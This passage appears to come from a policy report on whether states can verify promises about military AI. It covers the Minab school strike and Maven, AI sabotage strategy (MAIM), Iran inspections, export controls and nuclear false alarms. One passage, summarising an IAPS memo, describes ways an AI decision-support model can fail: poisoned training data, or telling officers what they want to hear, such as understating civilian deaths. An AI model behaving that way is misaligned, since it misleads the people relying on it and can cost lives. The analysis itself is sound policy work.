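| UN mission, September | Shalev | 157 | 123 |

The two lowest figures look the most reliable because the UN investigators' count nearly matches the prosecutor's, though both may have used the same local records. The prosecutor's breakdown of 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician adds up to 155, one short of his total. Nobody has published a complete list of the dead.

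### Why the school was on the target list

The competing accounts mostly agree that the error began in American databases, which still listed the site as an IRGC facility although the school had been separate from the base for about ten years. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes satellite images that show a single compound in 2013 and a fence and separate school entrance in 2016. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

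At least one American government analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The notes never reached the people who planned the strike. Bloomberg reported this, as summarized in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026).

Accounts differ on how much AI was to blame. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably resulted from a common human error. Semafor's sources also blamed people. By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's review were telling Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven. Planners had entered the school's location along with other possible targets, and Maven had recommended it as a target for the first day. Some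 users expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is not clear why.

Palantir denies that its software caused the error. Torpey reports that the company told Bloomberg it is not responsible for the data that go into Maven or for finding gaps in the intelligence. But the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that platforms of this kind can already flag old data and prompt further checks, so a failure to set them up properly would have been preventable. Outsiders cannot tell whether Maven could do this in February. If it could, the users' expectation was reasonable and someone had configured the system badly. If Maven gained the feature only after the strike, the users had misunderstood the tool.

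Most of these explanations could be true at once. The old record might have led to the same strike without any AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. In Minab, Maven may have mainly added speed, since a slower process would have left more time for someone to look at a recent photograph. The military had also cut the staff whose job was to prevent such mistakes. Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site before the missiles were launched.

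For verification, it matters less who was to blame than how outsiders learned each fact:

| Fact | How outsiders learned it | When |
|---|---|---|
| A school stood on the site | Satellite images, website, online maps | Public before the war |
| The weapon was a Tomahawk | Video and fragments | Soon after the strike |
| Maven recommended the site | Officials speaking to Bloomberg | September |
| Some staff relied too heavily on Maven | Officials speaking to Bloomberg | September |
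| Who approved the strike, what they saw and for how long | Still not public | – |
| Whether Claude played any part | Still not public | – |

Physical evidence and public images settled questions about the weapon and the building. Everything outsiders know about coupling came from people inside the system, and most of it took more than six months to emerge. A foreign intelligence service might have learned it sooner, but would also have needed insiders as sources.

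### What the suppliers know

The companies that make military AI could be another source. Palantir evidently knows Maven well. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, it worked with Central Command and the Pentagon's Maven office after the strike on dozens of changes, which let the system recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Maven still cannot correct the military's databases.

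Anthropic appears to know much less about how its model was used. According to The Next Web, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. A company that supplies a model to a classified network may not be able to see the questions officers type or what they do with the answers.

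A rival state would usually know even less, because it has no contract with the user, no engineers on the project and no right to ask questions. But Amodei's answer describes what he knew, and other employees may have known more. A rival also has spies and hackers, and could learn something from one stolen document that Anthropic has no way of finding out. It is safer to conclude that inspectors who visited the developer of a general-purpose model could learn about its capability, but that the developer might honestly be unable to tell them about its coupling.

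Commercial disputes can still reveal what a government wants. *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade* (Getto, 2026), an opinion piece for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes how the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to drop the safeguards that kept Claude out of fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered Claude removed from all military systems. Beijing could learn from the dispute that the Pentagon objected to this restriction, which no satellite could have shown. But the dispute does not show that the United States had built a fully autonomous weapon with Claude, or when each military office stopped using the model.

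### Failure with a human formally in control

Officials have not even said publicly whether a human approved the Minab strike. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October only that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is probably right, since the Pentagon maintains that commanders decide on every strike. If so, the strike would have satisfied all three of Bessent's versions of the Shenzhen understanding, because they require a human to be involved but do not require that person to have good information.

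The IAPS memo on decision support systems explains how such failures happen, separating technical faults in the AI from failures in how an institution uses it. On the technical side, an enemy might corrupt the model's training data or feed it false sensor readings. The model might also have learned to rank easily confirmed targets above those that matter, or to give officers the answers they want, for instance by understating likely civilian deaths. Researchers have seen these technical faults in experiments, but no public evidence suggests that any occurred in Minab.

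The institutional failures fit Minab better. Besides automation bias, they include confirmation bias (the tendency to accept information that matches what people already believe) and the gradual loss of skills that officers no longer practice. In the memo's illustrative example, analysts receive a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. If a system calculated that estimate from a record listing a school as a barracks, the number would be far too low, and the officer would see nothing wrong with it.

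American policy also has a gap here, because the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover systems that only recommend targets. IAPS wants to extend it so that a named person is accountable for each strike that involves AI-generated targets, officers review every target at each stage, and the system keeps readable records of its reasoning. Such records could help American investigators find out what went wrong, but they would help China only if Washington agreed to show them.

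From outside, these failures can look identical. A poisoned model, an old database and a hurried officer could each send a missile into the wrong building with a human's approval. A rival hit by mistake would also have to consider whether the attack was deliberate. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) suggests that states share test results and known weaknesses of their AI models in advance. If a disclosed weakness later caused an accident, the explanation would be easier to believe. This might work for a fault in a model, but it would help little in a case like Minab, where the weakness was in a secret database and in the habits of the staff.

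### Chinese military AI in public records

China has not fought a major war since 1979, so researchers have no Chinese strikes to study in this way. They rely mainly on documents that Chinese institutions publish.

Some are scientific papers. In November 2024, Reuters reported on a paper by six Chinese researchers, several of them from institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They had adapted Llama, a language model that the American company Meta lets anyone download, to answer military questions and support operational decisions. They trained the adapted model, ChatBIT, on only about 100,000 military dialogue records. The researchers did not say in the paper whether the PLA had put it into service.

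Other evidence comes from procurement notices, in which military units announce what they want to buy or who has won a contract. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined more than 2,800 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 and found many civilian companies and universities among the suppliers. In October 2025, Reuters reported that about a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioned models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

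These documents are good evidence that parts of the PLA want general-purpose AI and have experimented with it. They are much weaker evidence about coupling. A tender for a language model may not show whether the unit wants it for translation, logistics or choosing targets, and the product may have arrived late, worked badly or stayed in an office. Researchers may exaggerate their results to win funding. The most sensitive projects probably never appear in public, and China can publish less once it knows foreigners are reading. It could also plant false documents, as the United States did when it misled Soviet intelligence about its biological weapons.

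The public record also covers American military AI better than Chinese military AI. American officials leak to reporters, members of Congress write letters and companies argue with the Pentagon in public, so Beijing can read about Maven's failures in the press. Washington has no comparable view of the PLA. Even so, Americans have received little official information. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March what part Maven and other AI tools had played in Minab, and by late September the Pentagon had not answered publicly.

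### Why the war is a poor guide to a US-China crisis

The war between the United States and Iran does not show whether unchecked promises about AI lead to conflict. The United States attacked a much weaker country that had no nuclear weapons, and it attacked to stop a nuclear program, not because it suspected Iran of connecting AI to weapons. Iran's uncertainty about Maven also mattered little once the bombing began. In a crisis between two nuclear powers, each would have to decide whether responding to an ambiguous event was worth risking nuclear war, a decision nobody faced in this war.

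Shoker and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the reported use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine did not seem to provoke more retaliation than remotely piloted drones did. This is slight evidence against the thesis, but Russia and Ukraine were already fighting a full-scale war and often retaliated for drone strikes anyway, so an extra reaction to autonomy would have been hard to see.

Minab was also unusually easy to investigate. The missiles hit a building in a city, left fragments and killed children, whose deaths brought reporters and UN investigators to the case. An AI-assisted mistake against a warship or a computer network would leave less public evidence, and the victim might keep its findings secret. The strike may also not be typical, since it is one of 13,000 and outsiders know far less about how Maven performed on the others. If Maven recommended an empty warehouse that officers took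 for a weapons store, the error may never have become public.

The American government's explanation of the strike is the most troubling detail for a future crisis. According to Bloomberg's sources, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. Yet the president publicly blamed Iran in March and still said in June that he didn't think it was "us". If the building had been Chinese, Beijing would have had to weigh such statements against its own evidence while deciding how to respond.

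## Coercion by states that cannot check a rival's AI

A government that doubts a rival's promise about military AI may coerce the rival instead of waiting for proof. It might want to stop the rival from gaining a decisive lead, or to make it open its data centers and command systems to inspectors. Inspection would interrupt these two kinds of coercion at different points.

Coercion to stop a rival's lead starts when a state sees signs of a breakthrough, such as a surge in chip purchases or leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing. It threatens sanctions, sabotage or strikes unless the work stops. The rival can give in, hide the work, or hurry to finish before an attack comes. Inspectors could prevent the threat by showing that the new chips serve an ordinary cloud business. But if they found that the project was real, their report would confirm the state's fear and might lead it to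 attack sooner.

Coercion to gain access starts when a rival refuses to admit inspectors. The worried state treats the refusal as a sign of guilt, as Washington did with Iraq, and threatens to punish the rival for it. The rival may then admit inspectors, or keep them out because it expects them to collect targets for a later attack. Admitting them should end the pressure because it meets the worried state's demand, but the rival has to believe that it will, and both sides have to agree on how much access is enough.

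### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known plan for using such threats, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The plan concerns superintelligence in the older sense of the word, so it addresses capability, not coupling.

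The argument has three premises. First, rivals would want to stop a state's superintelligence project whatever the state promised, because a state that alone controlled superintelligence could develop weapons that overcame nuclear deterrence, and one that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Second, rivals could stop the project, because leading AI projects need data centers too large and hot to hide easily underground, depend on a fragile chip supply, and often have weak security. Third, a state that expected sabotage would hold back.

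Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the threats as an escalation ladder. A state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. It could then move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centers and their power supply, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down. Under the plan, states would also discuss their thresholds, build data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and accept inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from consumer services. The threat of sabotage is supposed to give states leverage to demand those inspections, so MAIM combines both aims of coercion.

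### Seeing the project and choosing a trigger

A state has to detect a rival's AI project before it can threaten it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold, gives several reasons why a state may fail to do so. Chips and data centers are unreliable signs of progress because better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Progress may also come too quickly for intelligence agencies to follow, and they would have many places to watch, since at least a dozen American laboratories develop leading models. Spying can also cause alarm, because documents that reveal a rival's progress would help the spying state catch up.

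False suspicion could lead a state to attack many harmless projects. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 large AI projects are real bids for dominance. Intelligence agencies correctly flag 45 of them, but also flag 10% of the 950 harmless projects (95). If a state attacked every flagged project, about two in three attacks would hit a harmless one. If inspections cut the share of harmless projects flagged to 1%, only about one in six would.

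Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely. They blame the race for superintelligence rather than MAIM, arguing that frightened states would spy on and sabotage each other even without MAIM. This is a reasonable defense of their plan, but they also concede much of the brittle-standoff thesis, since the danger they describe comes from states that fear a rival's project and cannot see it clearly.

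Deciding what should trigger an attack is a harder problem. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has an obvious trigger, a nuclear attack. For AI, Hendrycks has suggested using "intelligence recursion" as the trigger, meaning a large fleet of AI systems that design their successors without human researchers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that AI's share of the research will grow smoothly, so a state could approach the threshold in steps too small to justify an attack. A model that gets better at ordinary programming also gets better at AI research, whether or not its developer intended that.

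Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the limit. The comparison is imperfect because AI companies routinely automate more of their research and could cross a vague line without meaning to, whereas nobody shuts down a power grid in the course of normal business.

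The two sides also disagree about timing. MIRI considers it plausible that a recursion would move too fast for a rival to notice and respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. If MIRI is right, the trigger would have to come much earlier, perhaps when a state concentrates chips in large data centers. That would be easier to see, but the threat would then cover much harmless AI.

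MIRI also finds the argument about inspections circular. A state would threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, but it would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It could avoid this problem by threatening things unrelated to the suspected project, which MIRI compares to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to start with their own spying and add inspections over time. That might work where spies already see a good deal, but inspections are least needed in those cases.

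### Whether sabotage would last

Sabotage may only delay a project, because developers save copies of a model during training and can restart from the last good one. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In war games described in MIRI's essay, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both countries but stopped neither. Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

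A threat that only destroys the project may not deter at all. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state loses about as much by halting its program as by suffering an attack on it, so it might as well try. In simple terms, racing pays if

p × V > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance of succeeding despite sabotage, V is the value of success, and C is what a failed attempt costs beyond the lost project. If C is zero, any chance of success is worth taking. If V is nine times C, racing pays when the chance is above 10%. If V equals C, it pays only above 50%. Some of C is simply the money wasted on a failed project, but to raise it much further, the threatening state would have to attack things other than AI, and that would look much more like war.

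According to Hendrycks and Khoja, MAIM would be useful even against such a determined state. The state would have to spend money on protecting its data centers instead of on research, and if it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would learn how far it was willing to go. But the protection could make matters worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects become resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, rivals will have only missile attacks left to threaten.

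Governments also have good reasons unrelated to MAIM to protect AI projects, such as preventing theft. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit in advance to responses such as sanctions if another state steals American models or attacks AI infrastructure. If the United States adopted this policy, it would punish the sabotage that China is expected to carry out under MAIM.

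Rehman and colleagues therefore fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other obsessively and may start a war over ambiguous evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not rely on retaliation, because states would sabotage a project to remove a threat, not to avenge an attack. This distinguishes MAIM from nuclear deterrence, but the sabotaged state could still retaliate.

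In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates the chance that MAIM would work if the United States were in the lead. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would use attacks to delay American development by at least six months, and if it did so, a 60% chance that Washington would back down. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. They also imply a 17% chance that China attacks and Washington does not back down, though such a conflict might stay limited. The three estimates are one person's guesses. If all three were ten points lower, the chance that MAIM works would be 15%, and if they were ten points higher, it would be 39%.

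### Work from 2026 and the alternatives

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between two states as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would gain more by cooperating. The selfish action is sabotage, so both states choose it. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of striking first makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes dangers that both states share, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. Such results depend on the payoffs the modeler chooses, and it is unclear whether leaders see the same ones.

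Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country could dominate the others. He writes that most reports on Chinese officials' views describe them as expecting a gradual contest too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also finds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If neither government expects a sudden defeat, the first step toward coercion is missing, even though neither can check the other's AI.

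Mazarr proposes that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, instead of making threats. They would back this up with better intelligence, continued investment so that neither falls far behind, and above all resilience, so that neither could gain much by attacking. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how an AI model should behave.

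These ideas would reduce tensions, but they would not remove the need for checks. Mazarr's promise would itself be a declaration, and he accepts that there is too little trust for promises to be enough. The resilience he proposes includes hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, which would protect it from attack but also make it harder to count chips or prove that no secret data center exists.

### Iran, before and after the inspectors lost access

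Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American preemption against Iran's nuclear program. Iran is a useful test because inspectors had very good access at first and much less later:

| Period | What inspectors could see | What other governments did |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to May 2018 | Nuclear sites, uranium supplies and centrifuge production | Lifted many sanctions |
| May 2018 to February 2021 | Largely the same | The United States left the deal and restored sanctions |
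| February 2021 to June 2025 | Declared nuclear sites, but no longer centrifuge production | Kept up sanctions and negotiated on and off |
| June 2025 to February 2026 | Very little at the bombed enrichment sites | Israel and the United States bombed Iran, then attacked again |

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its enrichment of uranium and accepted some of the most intrusive inspections any country has agreed to. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump withdrew anyway in May 2018. Better inspections could have answered his complaint that inspectors had no unqualified right to visit military sites, but not his complaints that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its conduct in the region.

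Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In February 2021 it ended the extra access it had granted under the deal, and in 2022 it removed IAEA cameras. The agency could then no longer say how many centrifuges Iran had made or where they all were. This part of the history fits the thesis, since pressure led to less access, which gave other governments more reason to fear a secret plant.

But inspectors still visited Iran's declared enrichment sites, and what they found was alarming in itself. By May 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade and enough for about nine bombs if enriched further. On June 12 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, partly because Iran had not explained nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22. The IAEA's director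 general, Rafael Grossi, said in June that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

Inspection therefore did not prevent the attack, and some of its findings strengthened the attackers' case. Verified facts about a capability can frighten a rival as much as missing facts, because they do not show how the government intends to use it. Fuller access after 2021 might have calmed Israel and the United States, but it would not have changed the size of the stockpile.

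The strikes also made verification harder. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, inspectors left the country in July, and the agency could no longer confirm where the enriched uranium was. Some inspections resumed later, but not at the bombed enrichment plants. Eight months after the first American strikes, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote in November 2026 that American and Israeli efforts to destroy the program and force Tehran to negotiate it away had not yet succeeded.

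This is discouraging for MAIM, since Iran was a much easier target than the United States or China would be. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and it had few enrichment plants, whose locations were known from years of inspections.

### Agreed penalties

An agreement can replace improvised threats with penalties that both sides know in advance. Daley proposes that the United States and China define a significant breach beforehand, allow rapid challenges when something looks wrong, and raise the penalties in stages. The two countries might start with closer inspection and later suspend access to each other's markets. A government that found a small or accidental breach would then have options between ignoring it and starting a confrontation.

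Such penalties could make up for some weakness in detection. In the worked case based on Coe and Vaynman's model, a promise held only if intelligence had at least a 43% chance per period of catching a cheater before it succeeded. If penalties doubled what the cheater lost when caught in time, a 22% chance would be enough. Penalties would add no deterrence if the cheater had already succeeded and could ignore them.

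For AI, this could happen quickly. The Iran deal allowed up to 24 days to settle a dispute over access to a suspicious site, and UN sanctions returned 30 days after a formal complaint to the Security Council. Together, these steps could take 54 days, not counting the weeks the deal set aside for talks about a breach. The illustrative training run described earlier took 90 days on 32,000 chips. Under the Iran timetable, inspectors would have to report their suspicions by day 36 for the penalty to arrive before the run ended. With 64,000 chips, the run would take only 45 days, and even a report on the first day would be too late.

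Punishing the developer after training would not eliminate the model. In 2015 Iran shipped about 11 tons of enriched uranium to Russia, and inspectors could weigh it. A finished model, by contrast, fits on a few storage drives, and nobody can prove that its owner has deleted every copy. Daley therefore wants monitoring to work during training, when inspectors could still stop the run.

A breach of a promise about coupling is easier to repair. If a navy let software fire without an officer's approval, it could restore the officer's role and invite inspectors to confirm the change. Penalties that end when the violation ends would suit this case. Finding the violation is the hard part, and the navy could reverse the repair after the inspectors left.

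Somebody also has to decide whether a breach has occurred. If both governments must agree, the accused can block any penalty, and the United States and China each have a veto in the UN Security Council. The Iran deal avoided this problem with "snapback", under which sanctions returned after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. When one party can impose penalties this way, a veto cannot stop them, but other states can easily dispute them. In 2020 the United States tried to use snapback two years after leaving the deal, and most Council members refused to recognize the attempt. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, and when the sanctions returned a month later, Russia and China rejected them.

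Daley does not think technology can settle this question. A device may report that a data center exceeded a limit, but the governments would still have to decide whom to trust to interpret ambiguous evidence.

### Export controls

The United States already restricts China's access to AI chips without any agreement. The Commerce Department introduced broad controls in October 2022, partly because of the Chinese military's use of advanced computing. The controls avoid the main weaknesses of agreed penalties because they require no Chinese consent or inspectors in China, and they take effect before a model exists.

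The drawback of chip controls as coercion is that they do not depend on how China behaves. A penalty under an agreement begins when a state commits a breach and ends when the state corrects it. Chip controls would apply equally to a Chinese military that kept a human in charge of every weapon and to one that did not, so they give Beijing no reason to keep the Shenzhen promise. Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, but it would then have to treat them as negotiable rather than permanent.

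Some buyers also evade the controls. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, describe a case in which Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that reportedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. They also cite a Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents, which found at least 11 organizations seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. The Commerce Department has since issued an interim rule on such remote access, according to CNAS. Smuggling would also make future inspections harder, because owners of illegal chips have a strong reason to leave them out of an inventory.

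Export controls are the clearest documented case of coercion between states over military AI. Washington imposed them to limit China's capability, not because it suspected China of breaking a promise about human control. There is no public evidence that any state has threatened, sabotaged or attacked another to make it limit its military AI or admit inspectors. MIRI asked in 2025 why nobody had yet seen such threats or sabotage, only export controls. Governments may not fear AI as much as the theory assumes, or any sabotage may still be secret, as Stuxnet was until researchers discovered it in 2010.

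### The case against an agreement with China

Dodge and Hochberg think the United States should keep denying China chips rather than pursue arms control. They argue that China would sign an agreement and cheat, while American courts and institutions would make the United States comply. They also argue that an agreement that slowed everyone down would help China catch up, because it is behind in leading models and chips. They consider verification impossible because the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see.

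The point about unequal compliance is serious, since the Soviet biological weapons program showed how much a closed state can hide. But this is an argument against an agreement without checks, and on its own it would support stricter inspections.

The case against inspections is weaker. Dodge and Hochberg write that computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity cannot be inspected or capped, yet their own policy requires Washington to track chips, cloud access and engineers across much of the world. They present the leaks in today's controls as proof that an agreement would be unenforceable, but smugglers undermine unilateral controls just as much. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing these arguments, which they then edited.

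Their historical example supports a different conclusion from the one they draw. As they note, other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to act, so enforcement failed even though verification had worked.

China objects out of the opposite fear, that American proposals would lock in American superiority. Beijing has refused three-way nuclear talks with Washington and Moscow because their arsenals are much larger than its own, and in July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan. Its 2023 initiative on AI governance opposed technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures, a clear reference to export controls. China would have a more practical objection to compute monitoring, because declaring all its chips would show Washington where the export controls were leaking.

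The two governments also disagree about whether statements of intent or verification should come first. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first and has urged other nuclear states to do the same. It regards such promises as the basis for trust, and a weaker state has reason to fear that early transparency would expose its forces to attack. American officials have usually replied that nobody can verify a no-first-use promise. On military AI, Washington has so far accepted putting statements of intent first, as China prefers. In both Lima and Shenzhen, the two leaders agreed on intentions without providing for inspections.

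## False alarms, simulated crises and hotlines

According to the brittle-standoff thesis, suspicious rivals could start a war unintentionally by misreading an ambiguous event. Nuclear early-warning systems, the satellites, radars and computers used to detect incoming missiles, have produced several such events. None of the known cases led to an attack, so they provide evidence about what stops escalation as well as what might cause it.

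### Nuclear false alarms

On November 9, 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) reported a Soviet missile attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was about to call President Jimmy Carter when the warning turned out to be false. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, reports that a technician had mistakenly loaded a training exercise tape into a working NORAD computer. The plane from which a president can command the armed forces during an attack had already taken off without Carter. After six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and officials decided not to retaliate.

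NORAD then made sure that training tapes could not run on its main system, but other faults caused more alarms. The National Security Archive attributes the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 to computer tests and worn-out chips. American officers dealt with at least five warnings in about eight months, one of which came from a real launch:

| Date | Warning | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| October 3, 1979 | A missile from a submarine off Oregon | An old rocket body falling out of orbit |
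| November 9, 1979 | A large Soviet attack | Exercise data in a working computer |
| March 14, 1980 | A missile that might reach Alaska, Canada or Oregon | A real Soviet launch near the Kurile Islands |
| June 3 and 6, 1980 | A Soviet attack | A faulty computer chip |

Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, took the October call at four in the morning. It made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In June 1980, computers produced nearly the same false information twice in three days. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) reports that some Strategic Air Command crews started their engines the second time. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained of complacency about such alerts. Frequent false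 alarms may also have made officers more willing to doubt the next one, which is safer as long as no attack comes.

Treaty verification would have helped with almost none of these warnings. Even a complete count of Soviet missiles would not have revealed a training tape in an American computer. The satellites that cleared up the November alarm were national technical means, which needed no Soviet permission.

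The March 1980 launch differs because Moscow could have explained it in advance. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that launches from the area were not unusual, but that one missile's possible paths reached the tip of Oregon. A 1971 agreement required the two governments to announce launches only if the missile would fly beyond their own territory toward the other country. In 1988 they extended this to all launches of long-range land-based and submarine-based missiles. Such notices are a confidence-building measure, though the other side can check them by satellite.

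The Soviet Union had its own alarm on September 26, 1983, when a new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. He later explained that he did not trust the new system and that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Ground radars, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, picked up nothing. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile exhaust. Much of the story comes from Petrov himself, and his superiors might have waited for the radars even if he had reported an attack.

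Inspectors could not have prevented this alarm either. But Petrov's judgment depended on knowing that the United States had more than a thousand land-based missiles, so a first strike with only five made no sense. Satellites and arms control had made the size of each arsenal fairly well known. Verification can therefore help an officer recognize an implausible warning, even when it cannot check the warning itself. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what a real AI-enabled attack would look like.

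Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983, was ambiguous even though nothing malfunctioned. Staffs practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and Soviet commanders had to consider whether the exercise might hide preparations for a real attack. They flew more intelligence missions and put air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened readiness. American intelligence analysts concluded in a 1984 estimate that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of war. A presidential advisory board disagreed in 1990, and historians who have used declassified documents are still divided over whether Soviet leaders feared an attack or only Soviet intelligence was worried.

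Able Archer ended on schedule. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, had advised against answering the Soviet alert with an American one. He did not know how worried Moscow might be, so his restraint was partly luck. Advance notice and observers might have calmed Soviet officers, but the European rules on announcing exercises applied to large numbers of troops in the field, and Able Archer involved mostly headquarters staff and communications. Similar rules would probably not cover a rehearsal of AI-assisted command either.

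### How much an alarm proves

Even a good warning system can produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare. Suppose officers judge 10,000 situations, and an attack is under way in 100 of them. The system detects 90% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 5% of the other cases. It therefore gives 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about 15% of its 585 alarms are correct.

A second, independent system of the same quality would find nothing in 9 of the 90 real attacks and about 470 of the 495 false alarms. If it finds nothing, the chance of an attack falls to 9 in 479, or about 2%. If it also reports an attack, the chance rises to about 77%.

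A declaration offers no second check. A government that had launched an attack would repeat its peaceful promises just as readily as one that had not, so the promises leave the 15% where it was. They can only affect how likely an attack seemed before the alarm, and that matters a great deal:

| Chance of attack before the alarm | After one alarm | After a second system finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
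| 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 15% | 2% |
| 10% | 67% | 17% |
| 30% | 89% | 45% |

If officers in a crisis already put the chance of attack at 10%, an alarm followed by a clean second check leaves them slightly more worried than an alarm alone would if they had started at 1%. This is the best argument for connecting false alarms to unchecked promises about AI. A lack of verification did not cause the alarms of 1979 and 1983, but a government that suspects its rival has put software in charge of weapons would start with a higher estimate and find the same alarm more convincing. Inspectors who had recently examined the rival's systems could lower that estimate, though they could not help during the six minutes of an alarm.

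The second check must also be independent. If it repeated the first system's result half the time because both use the same data, it would confirm about 53% of false alarms instead of 5%. Two matching alarms would then be right only about 25% of the time, but officers who thought the systems were independent would believe the figure was 77%. General-purpose AI could cause this problem if the same language model summarized both satellite and radar data, since a single error could then appear in both summaries.

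### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have no nuclear war between states to study, so they have tested language models in invented crises. The best-known early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each run, a single model played the leaders of all eight invented nations over 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The team ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios: an invasion, a cyberattack and a neutral start.

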